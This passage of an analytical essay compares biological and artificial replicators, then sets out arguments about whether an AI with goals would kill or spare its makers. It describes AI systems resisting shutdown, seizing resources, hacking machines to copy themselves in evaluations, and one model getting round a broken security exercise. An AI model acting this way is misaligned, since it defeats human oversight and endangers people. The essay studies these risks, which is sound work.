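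The rabbits were evolving too. An epidemic that kills nine rabbits in ten selects very strongly for resistance, which spread through the wild population. The virus then became more dangerous again. Virus samples from the 1990s caused a lethal collapse of the immune system in laboratory rabbits, and some killed them faster than the original strain had. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways* interprets this as an arms race in which the virus adapted to overcome the resistance of wild rabbits. The virus and the rabbits have now coexisted for over 70 years, but the virus did not simply become milder.

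Human creators in the rabbits' position would probably survive as a species. If a replicator infected all eight billion people and killed 99.8% of them, 16 million would be left, and some of those would be resistant. But inherited resistance would take centuries to spread, because a human generation takes more than 20 years, whereas rabbits can breed at a few months old. People would normally rely on medicine and quarantine in the meantime, but a runaway replicator is one that has already defeated such measures.

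### Frogs that did not get a truce

Since the 1970s a fungus has helped drive some frog species extinct, which myxoma did not do to rabbits. The amphibian chytrid, *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, infects the skin and kills by disturbing the body's balance of salts and water. It has contributed to the decline of at least 500 amphibian species, 90 of which are extinct, according to the assessment cited in *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus*. Researchers have found the fungus in 1,375 of the 2,525 species sampled.

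Some biologists dispute these figures. *Bioclimatic and anthropogenic variables shape the occurrence of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* calls the 90 extinctions "presumed" and cites dissenting papers. Amphibians also suffer from habitat loss, pollution and pesticides, which makes it hard to tell how many species infection alone has killed, according to the review *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction*. But habitat loss is a poor explanation for the losses in Queensland, where at least 14 frog species died out or declined severely between 1979 and 1995 along mountain streams in undisturbed rainforest (*Endemic Infection of the Amphibian Chytrid Fungus in a Frog Community Post-Decline*).

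The fungus still has plenty of amphibian species to infect. Biologists have described more than 8,400, so even if it caused all 90 extinctions, it has eliminated only about 1% of them, and many more species carry it than have declined. It could be said to coexist with amphibians as a group, even though it may have wiped out 90 species. The makers of a replicator are a single species, so a replicator could coexist with life on Earth and still destroy them.

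Selection failed to protect those frogs because the trade-off restrains a pathogen only as far as it depends on the host it is killing. New infections fell as rabbits became scarce, but when a vulnerable frog species becomes scarce in a stream full of hardier frogs, the hardier ones keep infecting it until it dies out. The fungus may not need amphibians at all. In *Riders of a Modern-Day Ark*, the ecologist Ross Alford strongly suspected that it also lives on other things, though nobody had confirmed this.

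A pathogen that survives for a long time outside its hosts depends less on keeping them alive. *The Sit-and-Wait Hypothesis in Bacterial Pathogens* uses this idea to link durability in the environment to virulence. A germ that can survive in the soil for years doesn't need a sick animal to walk about and spread it. Some parasites spread only by killing the host, so its death doesn't limit their spread as it usually would.

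Selection also takes time, because milder variants must arise and then outcompete deadlier ones over many rounds of infection. The myxoma virus had a continent full of rabbits to infect and still took two years to become even slightly less lethal. A frog species that lives along a handful of streams may not last that long. The makers of a replicator may not either if it spreads around the world in a month, as Freitas's calculation allows.

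### Mirror bacteria

A mirror bacterium might combine all of these dangers. Many of life's molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. None exists, and evolution could not produce one from ordinary life, because it would have to reverse every such molecule at once. But biologists might eventually build one.

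In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium could escape most of the things that keep ordinary bacteria in check (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Viruses that infect bacteria could not infect it. Many of the organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to consume it, and most of the antibiotics that rival microbes produce might not affect it.

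Immune systems also recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. Before the human body makes antibodies against a protein, for example, immune cells usually have to cut it into pieces and display them. In experiments, mirror proteins resist this cutting and don't reliably provoke antibodies. Bacteria regularly enter through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy animal clears them. If its defences failed against mirror bacteria, the bacteria could multiply in its tissues without special adaptation to that animal. Adamala and colleagues therefore feared a pathogen that could infect an unusually wide range of species and persist in the environment between them.

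If they are right, the virulence trade-off would offer little protection. A mirror bacterium that lived in soil or water would lose very little by killing one person, or one species. Adamala and colleagues said they could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. That is weaker than a prediction, and it does not extend to all species. But the warning deserves some weight because most of the group began as sceptics, and some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

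Critics object first that a mirror bacterium would starve, because its enzymes would fit mirror nutrients, which are rare in nature. A recent modelling study found that mirror microbes in the wild would need a steady supply of mirror food or some entirely new way to feed, according to Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life*, which draws on a report in *New Scientist*. Adamala and colleagues had already partly answered this objection. Some nutrients have no handedness, and many ordinary bacteria can grow well on these alone. Such nutrients are present in many natural environments, including inside animals. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* adds that a lack of predators might make up for the scarcity of food.

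Both sides could be right about the biology they emphasise, because a population grows whenever its births exceed its deaths. Suppose an ordinary soil bacterium grows by 10% a day and loses 10% a day to viruses and predators, so its numbers stay level. A mirror version that grew by only 3% a day but lost only 1% would double about every 35 days. If it grew by 1% and lost 3%, it would die out. No mirror bacteria exist, so nobody has measured either rate.

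The second scientific objection concerns immunity. In slides for a workshop at the US National Academies, a sceptic points out that some immune defences have little to do with handedness. For instance, many of the small proteins with which animals kill microbes work mainly because they are positively charged. The sceptic also argues that the molecules a mirror pathogen uses to attack its host would not work, because they would not fit the host's molecules. Adamala and colleagues would reply that a bacterium needs no such molecules if nothing stops it from growing. Researchers can test part of this disagreement safely by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, which can't copy themselves.

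Other critics are more concerned about restrictions on research. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror molecules, says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror organisms are far beyond the reach of present-day science. He and others think a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall, quoted in Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*, calls the concerns "very theoretical". These are reasons to doubt that the danger is close or that a ban is the right response, but they don't show that an escaped mirror bacterium would be harmless.

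Governments have nevertheless begun to act. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million for work towards mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS, 2025). By July 2026 federal policy had reversed. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) classifies the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous research and prohibits federal funding for it. The policy leaves private funding for a working group to consider. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, published in The Straits Times after a meeting of experts in Singapore in September 2026, reported that UNESCO's bioethics committee had called for a global moratorium but that no binding worldwide ban existed.

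Most experts think it will be one to three decades before anyone can build a mirror organism, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a panel discussion in Geneva. Work on ordinary synthetic cells may be shortening that time. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported that they had used non-living chemicals to assemble a cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It was not a mirror cell, and The Straits Times does not count it as alive. Still, it suggests that the safest time to stop a mirror replicator, before the first one exists, will not last indefinitely.

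### The worm that got in its own way

Computer worms provide a test in which the replicator is entirely artificial. The Slammer worm began to spread on 25 January 2003 and initially doubled in number every 8.5 seconds, as Moore, Paxson and colleagues reported in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). Within ten minutes it had infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers, and it infected at least 75,000 in all. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had taken 37 minutes to double.

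Slammer had no instructions to damage anything, but its copies sent so much traffic that they clogged the networks they were spreading through. After about three minutes, many connections were full, so new copies had to compete with existing ones for capacity, and growth slowed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) compared the worm's spread with the logistic curve that earlier worms had followed. Slammer fitted the curve closely at first and then abruptly fell below it. On that curve, a worm that kept doubling every 8.5 seconds until it ran short of targets would have reached 90% of 75,000 machines in under three minutes.

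The congestion that slowed Slammer was a kind of self-limitation, but it did little for the victims. It cut off other users, disabled cash machines and led airlines to cancel flights, so, like the overheating in Freitas's calculations, it was a large part of the harm. It also came too late to save many of the vulnerable machines. Network operators began blocking the worm's traffic within the hour, which relieved the congestion, but by then Slammer had infected almost every computer it could.

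However fast it spread, Slammer could infect only computers that ran certain Microsoft database software and lacked a repair Microsoft had released months before. Most of the internet therefore escaped infection, although the congestion still affected it. Moore and colleagues thought the effects would probably have been far worse if the worm had carried destructive instructions or exploited a more widespread flaw.

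Slammer also illustrates why selection may fail to restrain self-copying machines. Myxoma virus became less lethal because each rabbit was a separate food supply. A strain that killed its rabbit too soon lost its food, while milder strains in other rabbits kept theirs. Slammer's copies shared the same network connections, so a copy that sent less traffic would have left more room for the others. Nanomachines feeding on the same forest would also share their food supply. A variant that copied itself slowly would save no food for its descendants, because faster neighbours would consume it first, and selection would favour speed until the forest was gone.

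Coexistence is more plausible if the machines' food comes in separate patches that are hard to travel between, so that variants that overconsume use up their own patches and die there. It also requires the machines to vary. If an engineer made each machine check its instructions for copying errors, to stop a swarm from evolving intelligence, the swarm could not evolve to consume less either.

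## The case that a replicator with goals would destroy its makers without hating them

A replicator with goals would not depend on natural selection for restraint. If it were consuming a forest, it could foresee the forest running out and cut back in time. But it would cut back only if that served its aim, and it might do better to use up the forest and replace it with something more productive. Some AI researchers expect that such a replicator would treat its makers the same way. It could kill them without hating them, because almost any open-ended aim is easier to achieve with more matter, more energy and fewer rivals.

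### Why different aims lead to the same behaviour

*The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), argued that advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracted them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gave the example of a robot that cares only about playing chess. The robot will try to stop anyone from switching it off, because it could then play no more chess. Extra computers would help it play, so it will try to break into other machines and copy itself onto them. It will also guard its goal, because a version of itself that preferred draughts would play less chess. Space, time, energy and matter are useful for almost any goal, and a robot that cares only about chess has no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

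The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this idea the *instrumental convergence thesis*. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues for the sake of something else, as most people pursue money. Some instrumental goals help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. We can therefore predict something about an agent's behaviour while knowing almost nothing about its final goals. Bostrom paired this with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine might care only about the digits of pi, so we can't rely on intelligence to make it kind.

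Even a goal that looks modest can lead a machine to use a lot of resources. Bostrom imagined a machine whose goals concern only its home planet. It could still use matter from other stars to build computers for planning and defences for the planet. He also considered a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep counting them, because each count would make it very slightly more certain that it had succeeded. It would never have a reason to stop if using extra resources had no downside and it had nothing better to do.

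One exception, given in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, is an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Bostrom added that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to do it easily or faces competitors as powerful as itself. The phrase "almost any goal" is also hard to apply to real systems, because developers don't choose goals at random, just as engineers don't choose replicator designs at random.

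### From gathering resources to killing the makers

A replicator could want more resources and still leave its makers alone, so the argument must also give it a reason to destroy them. The simplest is that living things contain usable energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, use figures from Freitas to estimate that an average square metre of land holds about 10⁸ joules in plants and other living matter, and receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day. Burning that living matter would therefore yield as much energy as about ten days of sunlight. A replicator might want that energy immediately, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach, and any delay slightly reduces the matter it can eventually collect.

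However, the biosphere would matter as fuel mainly at the beginning. Freitas estimates that burning all of it would release only as much energy as the Sun gives off in about a quarter of a millisecond. A replicator confined to the Earth might find that energy well worth taking, but one that already had the Sun's full output would gain only a little from it.

A replicator could also kill its makers without touching them, by taking their sunlight. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with energy collectors, an arrangement now known as a Dyson sphere. The Earth would freeze, as people who make this argument usually say, if the collectors stored the energy or beamed it elsewhere. But machines that used the energy for computing would turn it into heat, which they would have to give off. If they orbited closer to the Sun than the Earth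 does and radiated evenly in all directions, about as much energy would reach the Earth as before, but as infrared. The Earth might then be dark but not frozen, and nearly everyone would still starve because crops can't grow on infrared.

Machines could starve their makers as a side effect, even without blocking sunlight. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which robots become the main producers and consumers in the world economy. Covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines becomes more profitable than growing food on it. Pollution that harms people also increases, because it doesn't affect the machines. Most people starve within a few years, although nobody set out to kill them. The story is an illustration, not a forecast, and its robots gain power legally over several years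 instead of escaping from a laboratory.

A third reason to kill the makers is that they could build a rival. People who have built one superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human, could build another with different aims. The second might be able to act against the first even if people could not. Killing the makers may be easier than preparing for whatever they build next. This reason doesn't apply to animals such as dolphins, though a replicator might still regard them as fuel.

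The threat of a rival gives the replicator a good reason to stop its makers from building one, but not always a reason to kill them. It could destroy their chip factories and watch for new ones, or confine the makers themselves. Whether it killed them would depend on which method took fewer resources and worked more reliably. A rival would also be most dangerous early on, when the replicator was still weak and might need people to keep its power stations running. Later it could kill them more easily, but they would pose less of a threat.

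### What follows from indifference

Benson-Tilsen and Soares put part of this reasoning into mathematical form. They divide the universe into regions and imagine an agent that scores the final state of each one:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i, Uᵢ(sᵢ) is the value the agent places on that state, and U(s) is the total. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if Uᵢ is the same whatever happens there. It can spend resources on actions in any region, and some actions produce more resources than they use. It always chooses a plan with the highest possible U(s).

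Suppose the makers live in a region to which the agent is indifferent, so that the region adds the same constant to its score whether they live or die. Let u be the best score the agent could get from all the other regions without taking anything from the makers. If it could extract a surplus of resources from the makers' region and use that surplus to score more than u elsewhere, then every best plan takes resources from the makers' region. This is because a plan that takes nothing scores at most u plus the constant, and the plan that extracts the surplus scores more than that.

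Even if the agent could find far more energy elsewhere, it could take its makers' resources as well. Anyone who argues that it would leave the makers alone therefore has to show that extracting the resources in their region would use up more than the agent would gain.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give an example in which every region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible outside the makers' region. If there are enough 0s elsewhere for it to change, it burns every digit in the makers' region, or all but one. An agent that also wants 1s in the makers' region still changes or burns nearly every 0 there. A replicator might likewise care a great deal about the surface of the Earth and still ruin it for the people living there, if it cared about something they did not.

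The proof also covers an agent that cares slightly about what happens in its makers' region. It will still take the makers' resources if this improves its score elsewhere by more than it could lose in that region. But if taking the resources would gain it almost nothing, even a very weak preference for the makers' survival might save them. The result is therefore much less threatening when the agent is nearly indifferent than when it is completely indifferent.

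The model is highly simplified. It assumes that the agent knows everything it needs to know, always finds the best plan and stands outside the world it acts on. It also assumes that what happens in one region affects another only through the resources the agent gains or loses. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that a real system, with limited computing power, might not find the plans their ideal agent would choose.

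### Plenty of room elsewhere

Many people doubt that a replicator with the whole solar system to use would bother with a planet as small as Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute a version of this view to the physicist Frank Tipler, who thought resources were so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone.

We can calculate what leaving us our sunlight would cost. Sunlight that has travelled a distance d from the Sun is spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth, with radius r, blocks a disc of area πr². The share of sunlight that falls on the Earth is therefore

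πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d²

With r at 6.4 million metres and d at 150 billion metres, this comes to about 4.5×10⁻¹⁰. A replicator that surrounded the Sun with collectors but left a gap for the Earth's usual daylight would give up less than half a billionth of the energy it could collect.

But sparing its makers would still take some resources, and an indifferent replicator would get nothing in return. The same share of a $170 billion fortune is about $77. Someone that rich would never miss $77, but most strangers who asked for it would get nothing. Billionaires do give far larger sums to charity, but they give to causes they want to support. Likewise, the solar system is so large that a replicator could spare its makers by giving up a tiny share of its resources, but that wouldn't make it want to.

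Abundance might not last long either. A population of solar-powered machines that began by collecting as much sunlight as falls on the Earth would need 31 more doublings to collect all the Sun's light. If each doubling took a year and there were enough material, the machines could go from leaving almost all the sunlight unused to using all of it within 31 years. A collector placed in the last gap would produce about as much energy as any other, so the machines would have as much reason to fill that gap as they had to fill the earlier ones.

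### What trade can guarantee

The makers might hope to keep their sunlight by trading with the replicator. J. Storrs Hall, who coined the word "aerovore", expected powerful AI systems to behave ethically because they would profit from trade, according to Benson-Tilsen and Soares. He appealed to *comparative advantage*, a principle associated with the economist David Ricardo, which says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything.

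Suppose a rich country needs 6 hours of work to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while a poor country needs 10 hours to make either batch. To make 10 hotdogs, the rich country gives up the 22.5 buns it could have made in the same 6 hours. The poor country gives up only 15 buns, even though its workers are slower at making hotdogs.

If the countries trade, the rich one makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, and the poor one makes 45 hotdogs. They then swap 30 buns for 15 hotdogs, so each ends up with what it wanted.

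| | Hours of work without trade | Hours of work with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 26 | 25 |
| Poor country | 50 | 45 |

Both countries save time, but the calculation compares trading only with not trading and leaves out the possibility that the rich country takes the poor country's land. Trade saves the rich country one hour. If it could seize the land, work it with its own machines and save two hours after accounting for the fighting, it would do better to invade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach the same conclusion in their model, where an agent trades only while it gains more from trade than it would from force.

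An attacker's likely losses are often high enough to keep the peace. Some countries with hardly any army have gone uninvaded for decades because their neighbours would gain little from conquering them and might lose a lot. For the same reason, a replicator might spare people who could sabotage its machines or fight back. But its likely losses shrink as the gap in power grows. If the replicator could kill everyone before anyone resisted, even a small gain from their land or sunlight might outweigh the remaining risk.

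Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that a worker can earn enough to live on. A human body uses about 100 watts of food energy. If a machine could do someone's job on 10 watts, an employer who cared only about cost would pay that person no more than the price of about 10 watts. Even if they still had a comparative advantage in the job, their wage would buy only a tenth of the energy they needed to survive. The textbook example assumes that the workers in both countries survive whatever they earn, which was not true of horses once cars replaced them.

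Someone could therefore accept everything economists say about trade and still expect the makers to die. Trade protects them only if they can offer something worth more to the replicator than their land, sunlight and the energy that keeps them alive, or if the replicator would lose more than it gained by taking those things by force.

### Replicators that stop early

The argument so far applies to agents that would always prefer a little more. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon proposed a decision-maker that "satisfices", meaning that it accepts any plan that meets a set standard, without searching for the best one. A replicator that was satisfied with a few gigawatts could leave nearly all the sunlight for everyone else.

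The usual reply is that a satisficer might accept a very destructive plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that it could meet its standard by building a second, powerful agent to pursue the goal for it, much as a lazy person might leave all the work to tireless servants. The second agent might never stop, even though the replicator that built it was modest.

This reply shows that satisficing can be dangerous, but not that it usually is. An agent that accepts any adequate plan might just as easily accept a low-impact one. Building a powerful successor takes work and might go wrong, so a lazy agent has some reason not to try. Bostrom's paperclip example has a similar weakness, because his machine would keep checking forever only if it saw no downside to checking. If it placed even a small value on saving energy, it would stop once another check was no longer worth the electricity.

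The replicator might also have many goals. If training left it with a hundred, and 99 were easy to satisfy, it could still use everything left over to pursue the last one. Some researchers think at least one such hard-to-satisfy goal is likely, because a goal that applies to the whole world is simpler than one with limits on space, time and effort. This claim is difficult to test because nobody knows how to read a complete list of goals from a trained AI system.

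Developers may also reject an AI system that does little. If a company's system escaped and then ran harmlessly on a single solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Customers pay for systems that keep working on hard problems, and training rewards that persistence. In 2024 OpenAI reported that one of its models, given a broken computer-security exercise, found a way around the fault instead of giving up. But training does not always produce persistence. Some game-playing programs trained only to win take longer than necessary to finish once victory is certain, because they were not rewarded for winning quickly.

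Even if most replicators stop early, competition between developers could produce one that doesn't. Suppose each new runaway replicator has a 10% chance of having open-ended aims, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the first ten has such aims is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. After twenty it is about 88%. A replicator with modest aims would leave its makers free to build more, unless it decided to stop them. It might do so to protect itself, because a later replicator with open-ended aims could take its few gigawatts too.

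### The assumptions that matter most

The argument depends most on the replicator being completely indifferent to its makers. Critics reply that even slight concern could be enough for them to survive, since sparing them would take so few resources. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that a machine with a simple goal would probably be easier to build than one with human values, but that was before developers began training their leading systems on enormous quantities of human writing. These systems may acquire some concern for people from that writing, or they may only learn to write as though they had.

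The replicator's goals also have to be open-ended enough that it can always use the last piece of land or ray of sunlight. It is easy to imagine a replicator with such goals but hard to establish that one would have them. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would meet this condition, while one whose goal is to make 32 paperclips without wasting electricity would not.

Finally, the replicator needs overwhelming power. If its makers could resist effectively or withhold something it needs, it might do better to bargain with them. A runaway replicator is beyond its makers' control but may not have this much power. For example, software that nobody can delete may still depend on people to keep the electricity on.

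An indifferent replicator with open-ended aims and overwhelming power would very probably kill its makers. But a replicator can have goals without being like that. One whose goal was to use as few resources as possible could escape all control and still leave its makers alive. The argument therefore gives a serious reason to expect destruction from the kind of replicator that some AI researchers fear most, but it does not prove that every replicator with goals would destroy its makers.

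### How close present AI systems are

Current AI systems can copy themselves in tests, but only as software running on existing computers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI system deploying a working copy of its model weights (the numbers it learned in training), program code and operating environment on other machines without human supervision.

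*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) claimed to provide the first evidence that AI systems could complete this whole process. Earlier evaluations had found that leading systems failed even at some of the separate steps. In May 2026 a group at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported results from a harder version, in which the model first had to break into the machine that would hold the copy. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, found rapid improvement between successive models from Anthropic (the Claude models) and OpenAI (the GPT models):

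| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

These models had no access to their own weights, so instead of strictly copying themselves, they installed copies of Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download. The Qwen models did copy themselves, and the best of them succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, or 33%. In one trial, a Qwen model copied itself, that copy made a second, and the second made a third, all in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help after the start. The researchers ended the trial while the last copy was still working.

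The target machines were deliberately easy to break into and had no further defences, so the success rates would probably be lower against well-protected computers. Air and colleagues also told the models what to do, so their results measure whether a model can copy itself when asked and give little idea of whether it would try unprompted. The success rates leave out runs in which the model refused, as GPT-5.4 did in 46 of its 82 runs. However, Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when their work came under pressure.

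Self-copying may soon require much less powerful computers. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic reported tests on internet-connected household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, small models could carry out the separate steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some of the security. Anthropic expected small models to complete the sequence on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Mint's *From smart TVs to ovens* notes that the experiments don't show AI systems spreading independently in the real world.

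An AI system that spread in this way might be extremely hard to remove, and so might qualify as a runaway replicator. But it would be far from the kind that could take the Earth's sunlight, because it could spread only to computers that people had already built, and it would depend on people for electricity, repairs and replacement parts. In the terms used for physical machines, it would lack production closure, because it could copy its software but not make a chip, a solar panel or a power station. If it killed its makers, its copies would stop running when the power failed.

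That dependence would protect people only while it lasted. A replicator that could plan ahead might persuade or pay people to build automated mines, factories and power stations. It would then have a reason to keep its makers alive until the factories could run without them.

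## The case that it would spare its makers because sparing is cheap

An indifferent replicator would take its makers' land and sunlight however little it gained, but one that cared even slightly about them might not. If it valued their survival at two billionths of everything it could ever collect, it would spare them when their deaths would add only one billionth.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, made this argument in a 2023 debate with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares had helped write the mathematical model of indifferent agents described above. The two were discussing AI takeover, in which AI systems seize effectively all power against their developers' intentions. Most of the physical copying would come afterwards, as those systems covered the Earth with factories and power stations and then spread into space.

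### Why an AI system might care a little

Christiano began with how people treat weaker creatures. Many people want a cow to have what the cow wants, which is different from liking the look of cows in a field. He thought humanity would devote far more than a millionth of its resources to the wishes of whatever weak creatures existed. A trillionth of those resources would be only about $100 a year in total, and people spend more than that on many things they care about only slightly, including gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

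An AI system might learn a similar concern from the human writing in its training data, and its developers also reward it for treating people well. Training might remove a strong concern for others if that concern made the system worse at its job, but a concern that led it to devote a trillionth of its resources to them would hardly affect its work. Humans ended up with some kindness even though evolution had no goal of producing it. Christiano conceded that a system trained for long enough in situations where kindness was a serious handicap would stop being kind.

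Christiano estimated that killing everyone could increase an AI system's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Most of that gain would come from speed. Factories that expanded as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and he guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would delay them by about a month. That delay would put some galaxies permanently out of reach. If all the galaxies now within reach slip away over five billion years, a year's delay would lose about one part in five billion of them, and a month's delay about one part in 60 billion, which falls within his range. Leaving the Earth its sunlight would mean giving up far less, since the Sun is only one star.

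Christiano still gave takeover about a 50% chance of killing billions, and thought it would be a grave and irreversible step even if it killed fewer. He was disagreeing with people who put the chance near 99%. He sometimes shortened his estimate to a 50% chance of "killing everyone", but his more careful statements refer to billions of deaths, which humanity could survive as a species. He expected most of the danger to come from wars between AI systems, from weak systems that had to kill to win, and from systems with other goals that conflicted with human survival. He thought it less likely that a system would kill everyone simply because it didn't care about them.

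Humans are a mixed example of slight kindness. They kill tens of billions of farm animals a year, although many of the people who eat them would prefer that the animals not suffer. This is consistent with Christiano's argument, because people get something they value from the killing. But then slight concern protects the weak only when there is almost nothing to gain by harming them.

### Kindness of the wrong kind

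Soares agreed that an AI system that used a trillionth of its resources on people in the right way might well give them an enjoyable future, but he doubted that it would use them that way. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he noted that horses are still around, long after they stopped being useful, because some people like having them. An AI system that felt the same about people would keep them too, but nobody knows how to make one that does. His earlier essay, *Niceness is unnatural*, argued that human niceness depends on many details, such as how long people stay patient and which kinds of cheating they notice. A mind that differed in those details might not be nice in any sense that would help us.

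Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI system that cares slightly about "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish within a small budget, and so destroy humanity when somebody wished for that. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or steer their development towards its own odd tastes. If it counted all animals as people, it might build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might turn everyone into software and leave them alone, in which case the first person to master the simulated world would rule it until the stars died.

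Soares and Yudkowsky think a partly successful AI system is more likely to have some humanlike drives, such as a sort of curiosity, and no proper concern for people than to have all the right human values with a low weight on them. Many people imagine the second outcome, but lowering the weight on a goal only reduces the resources needed to satisfy it and doesn't make it easier to specify. If developers could get a system to devote even a trillionth of its resources to people in the right way, they would already have solved most of the problem of making it devote a lot more. For the same reason, a system that behaves well 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% kind.

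Christiano answered that helping people doesn't require that much precision. If the people you're trying to help hate what you propose, you can propose something else, and it isn't hard to discover that they don't want to die. Respecting people's wishes usually includes letting them run their own lives. He was also unpersuaded by the list of accidents behind human niceness. If ten unrelated causes each made humans a bit kinder, other minds would probably have causes of their own, and humans would be less likely to be a rare exception. He thought such doubts could reduce the chance of slight kindness to about 50% or somewhat lower, but not to nearly zero.

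Soares's reply is a stronger argument that the makers would lose their freedom than that they would die. In most of his and Yudkowsky's examples, people still exist but live under somebody else's rules or inside a computer. Soares said during the exchange that he had moved somewhat towards expecting an AI system to keep people and warp them instead of killing them.

Another of his arguments does bear on survival. An AI system that prefers to have humans around might satisfy that preference better with something else, such as an "improved" human of its own design, much as a plush toy can satisfy a child who wants a pet. The people who already existed would then be in the way. Christiano's kind of concern avoids this because it is for particular creatures and what they want, and a substitute doesn't give them that. Survival therefore depends heavily on whether an AI system would care about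 the people who exist or only about having something like them. Evolution gave humans some of both kinds of concern, and nobody has a good way to tell which, if either, a future AI system would have.

### The price of each kind of survival

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an organisation that works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, used reasoning like Christiano's to estimate probabilities. He called the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. His figures are personal judgements, not based on experiments or past cases.

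He agreed with Soares that an all-powerful AI system with no motive to keep people alive would kill them all, perhaps by boiling the oceans as it built up its industry. But he thought it could keep them alive very cheaply, and more cheaply still if it was willing to save less:

| What the AI system preserves | Likely delay | Share of its eventual resources |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's environment, with people in it | Probably under a year | Probably under a billionth |
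| People, in shelters | Probably under a month | Less than the row above |
| Uploads only (minds run as software from brain scans) | Time to scan everyone | Perhaps a trillionth |

In the middle row's scenario, the system builds at full speed until it can make shelters. It then holds back just long enough to move people into them, and carries on wrecking the planet outside. Greenblatt thought that giving the survivors a star later would set the system back very little compared with that early delay.

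Only the top row leaves people alive and free. People in shelters would be contained rather than spared. A system with only a slight motive to save people is also more likely to choose the outcomes that use fewer resources. If it were prepared to give up only a trillionth of its resources, it could save uploads but might not be able to spare the Earth. Greenblatt counted uploading as death unless the person agreed to it or would accept it on reflection. Many people would call it death regardless, so they wouldn't count the bottom row as survival.

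### A small preference or a small share

One reader commenting on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thought that an AI system that cares slightly about people usually wouldn't use even a billionth of its resources to save them. Similarly, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents would buy only peaches rather than spend 1% of their fruit money on apples.

Some simple mathematics shows what they are disagreeing about. Suppose the system can reach ten billion galaxies and the delay needed to save people costs it one of them. Let G be the number of galaxies it ends up with and h the value it places on people's survival. If every galaxy is worth as much to it as any other, its score when people survive is

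U = G + h

and its score when they die is just G. Saving them loses one galaxy and gains h, so it saves them only if h is greater than 1, meaning that it values humanity more than a hundred billion stars. Now suppose that each extra galaxy matters less to it than the one before, as an extra dollar matters less to a rich person:

U = ln(G) + h

Losing one galaxy out of ten billion now lowers the score by about 0.0000000001. Any h larger than that saves everyone.

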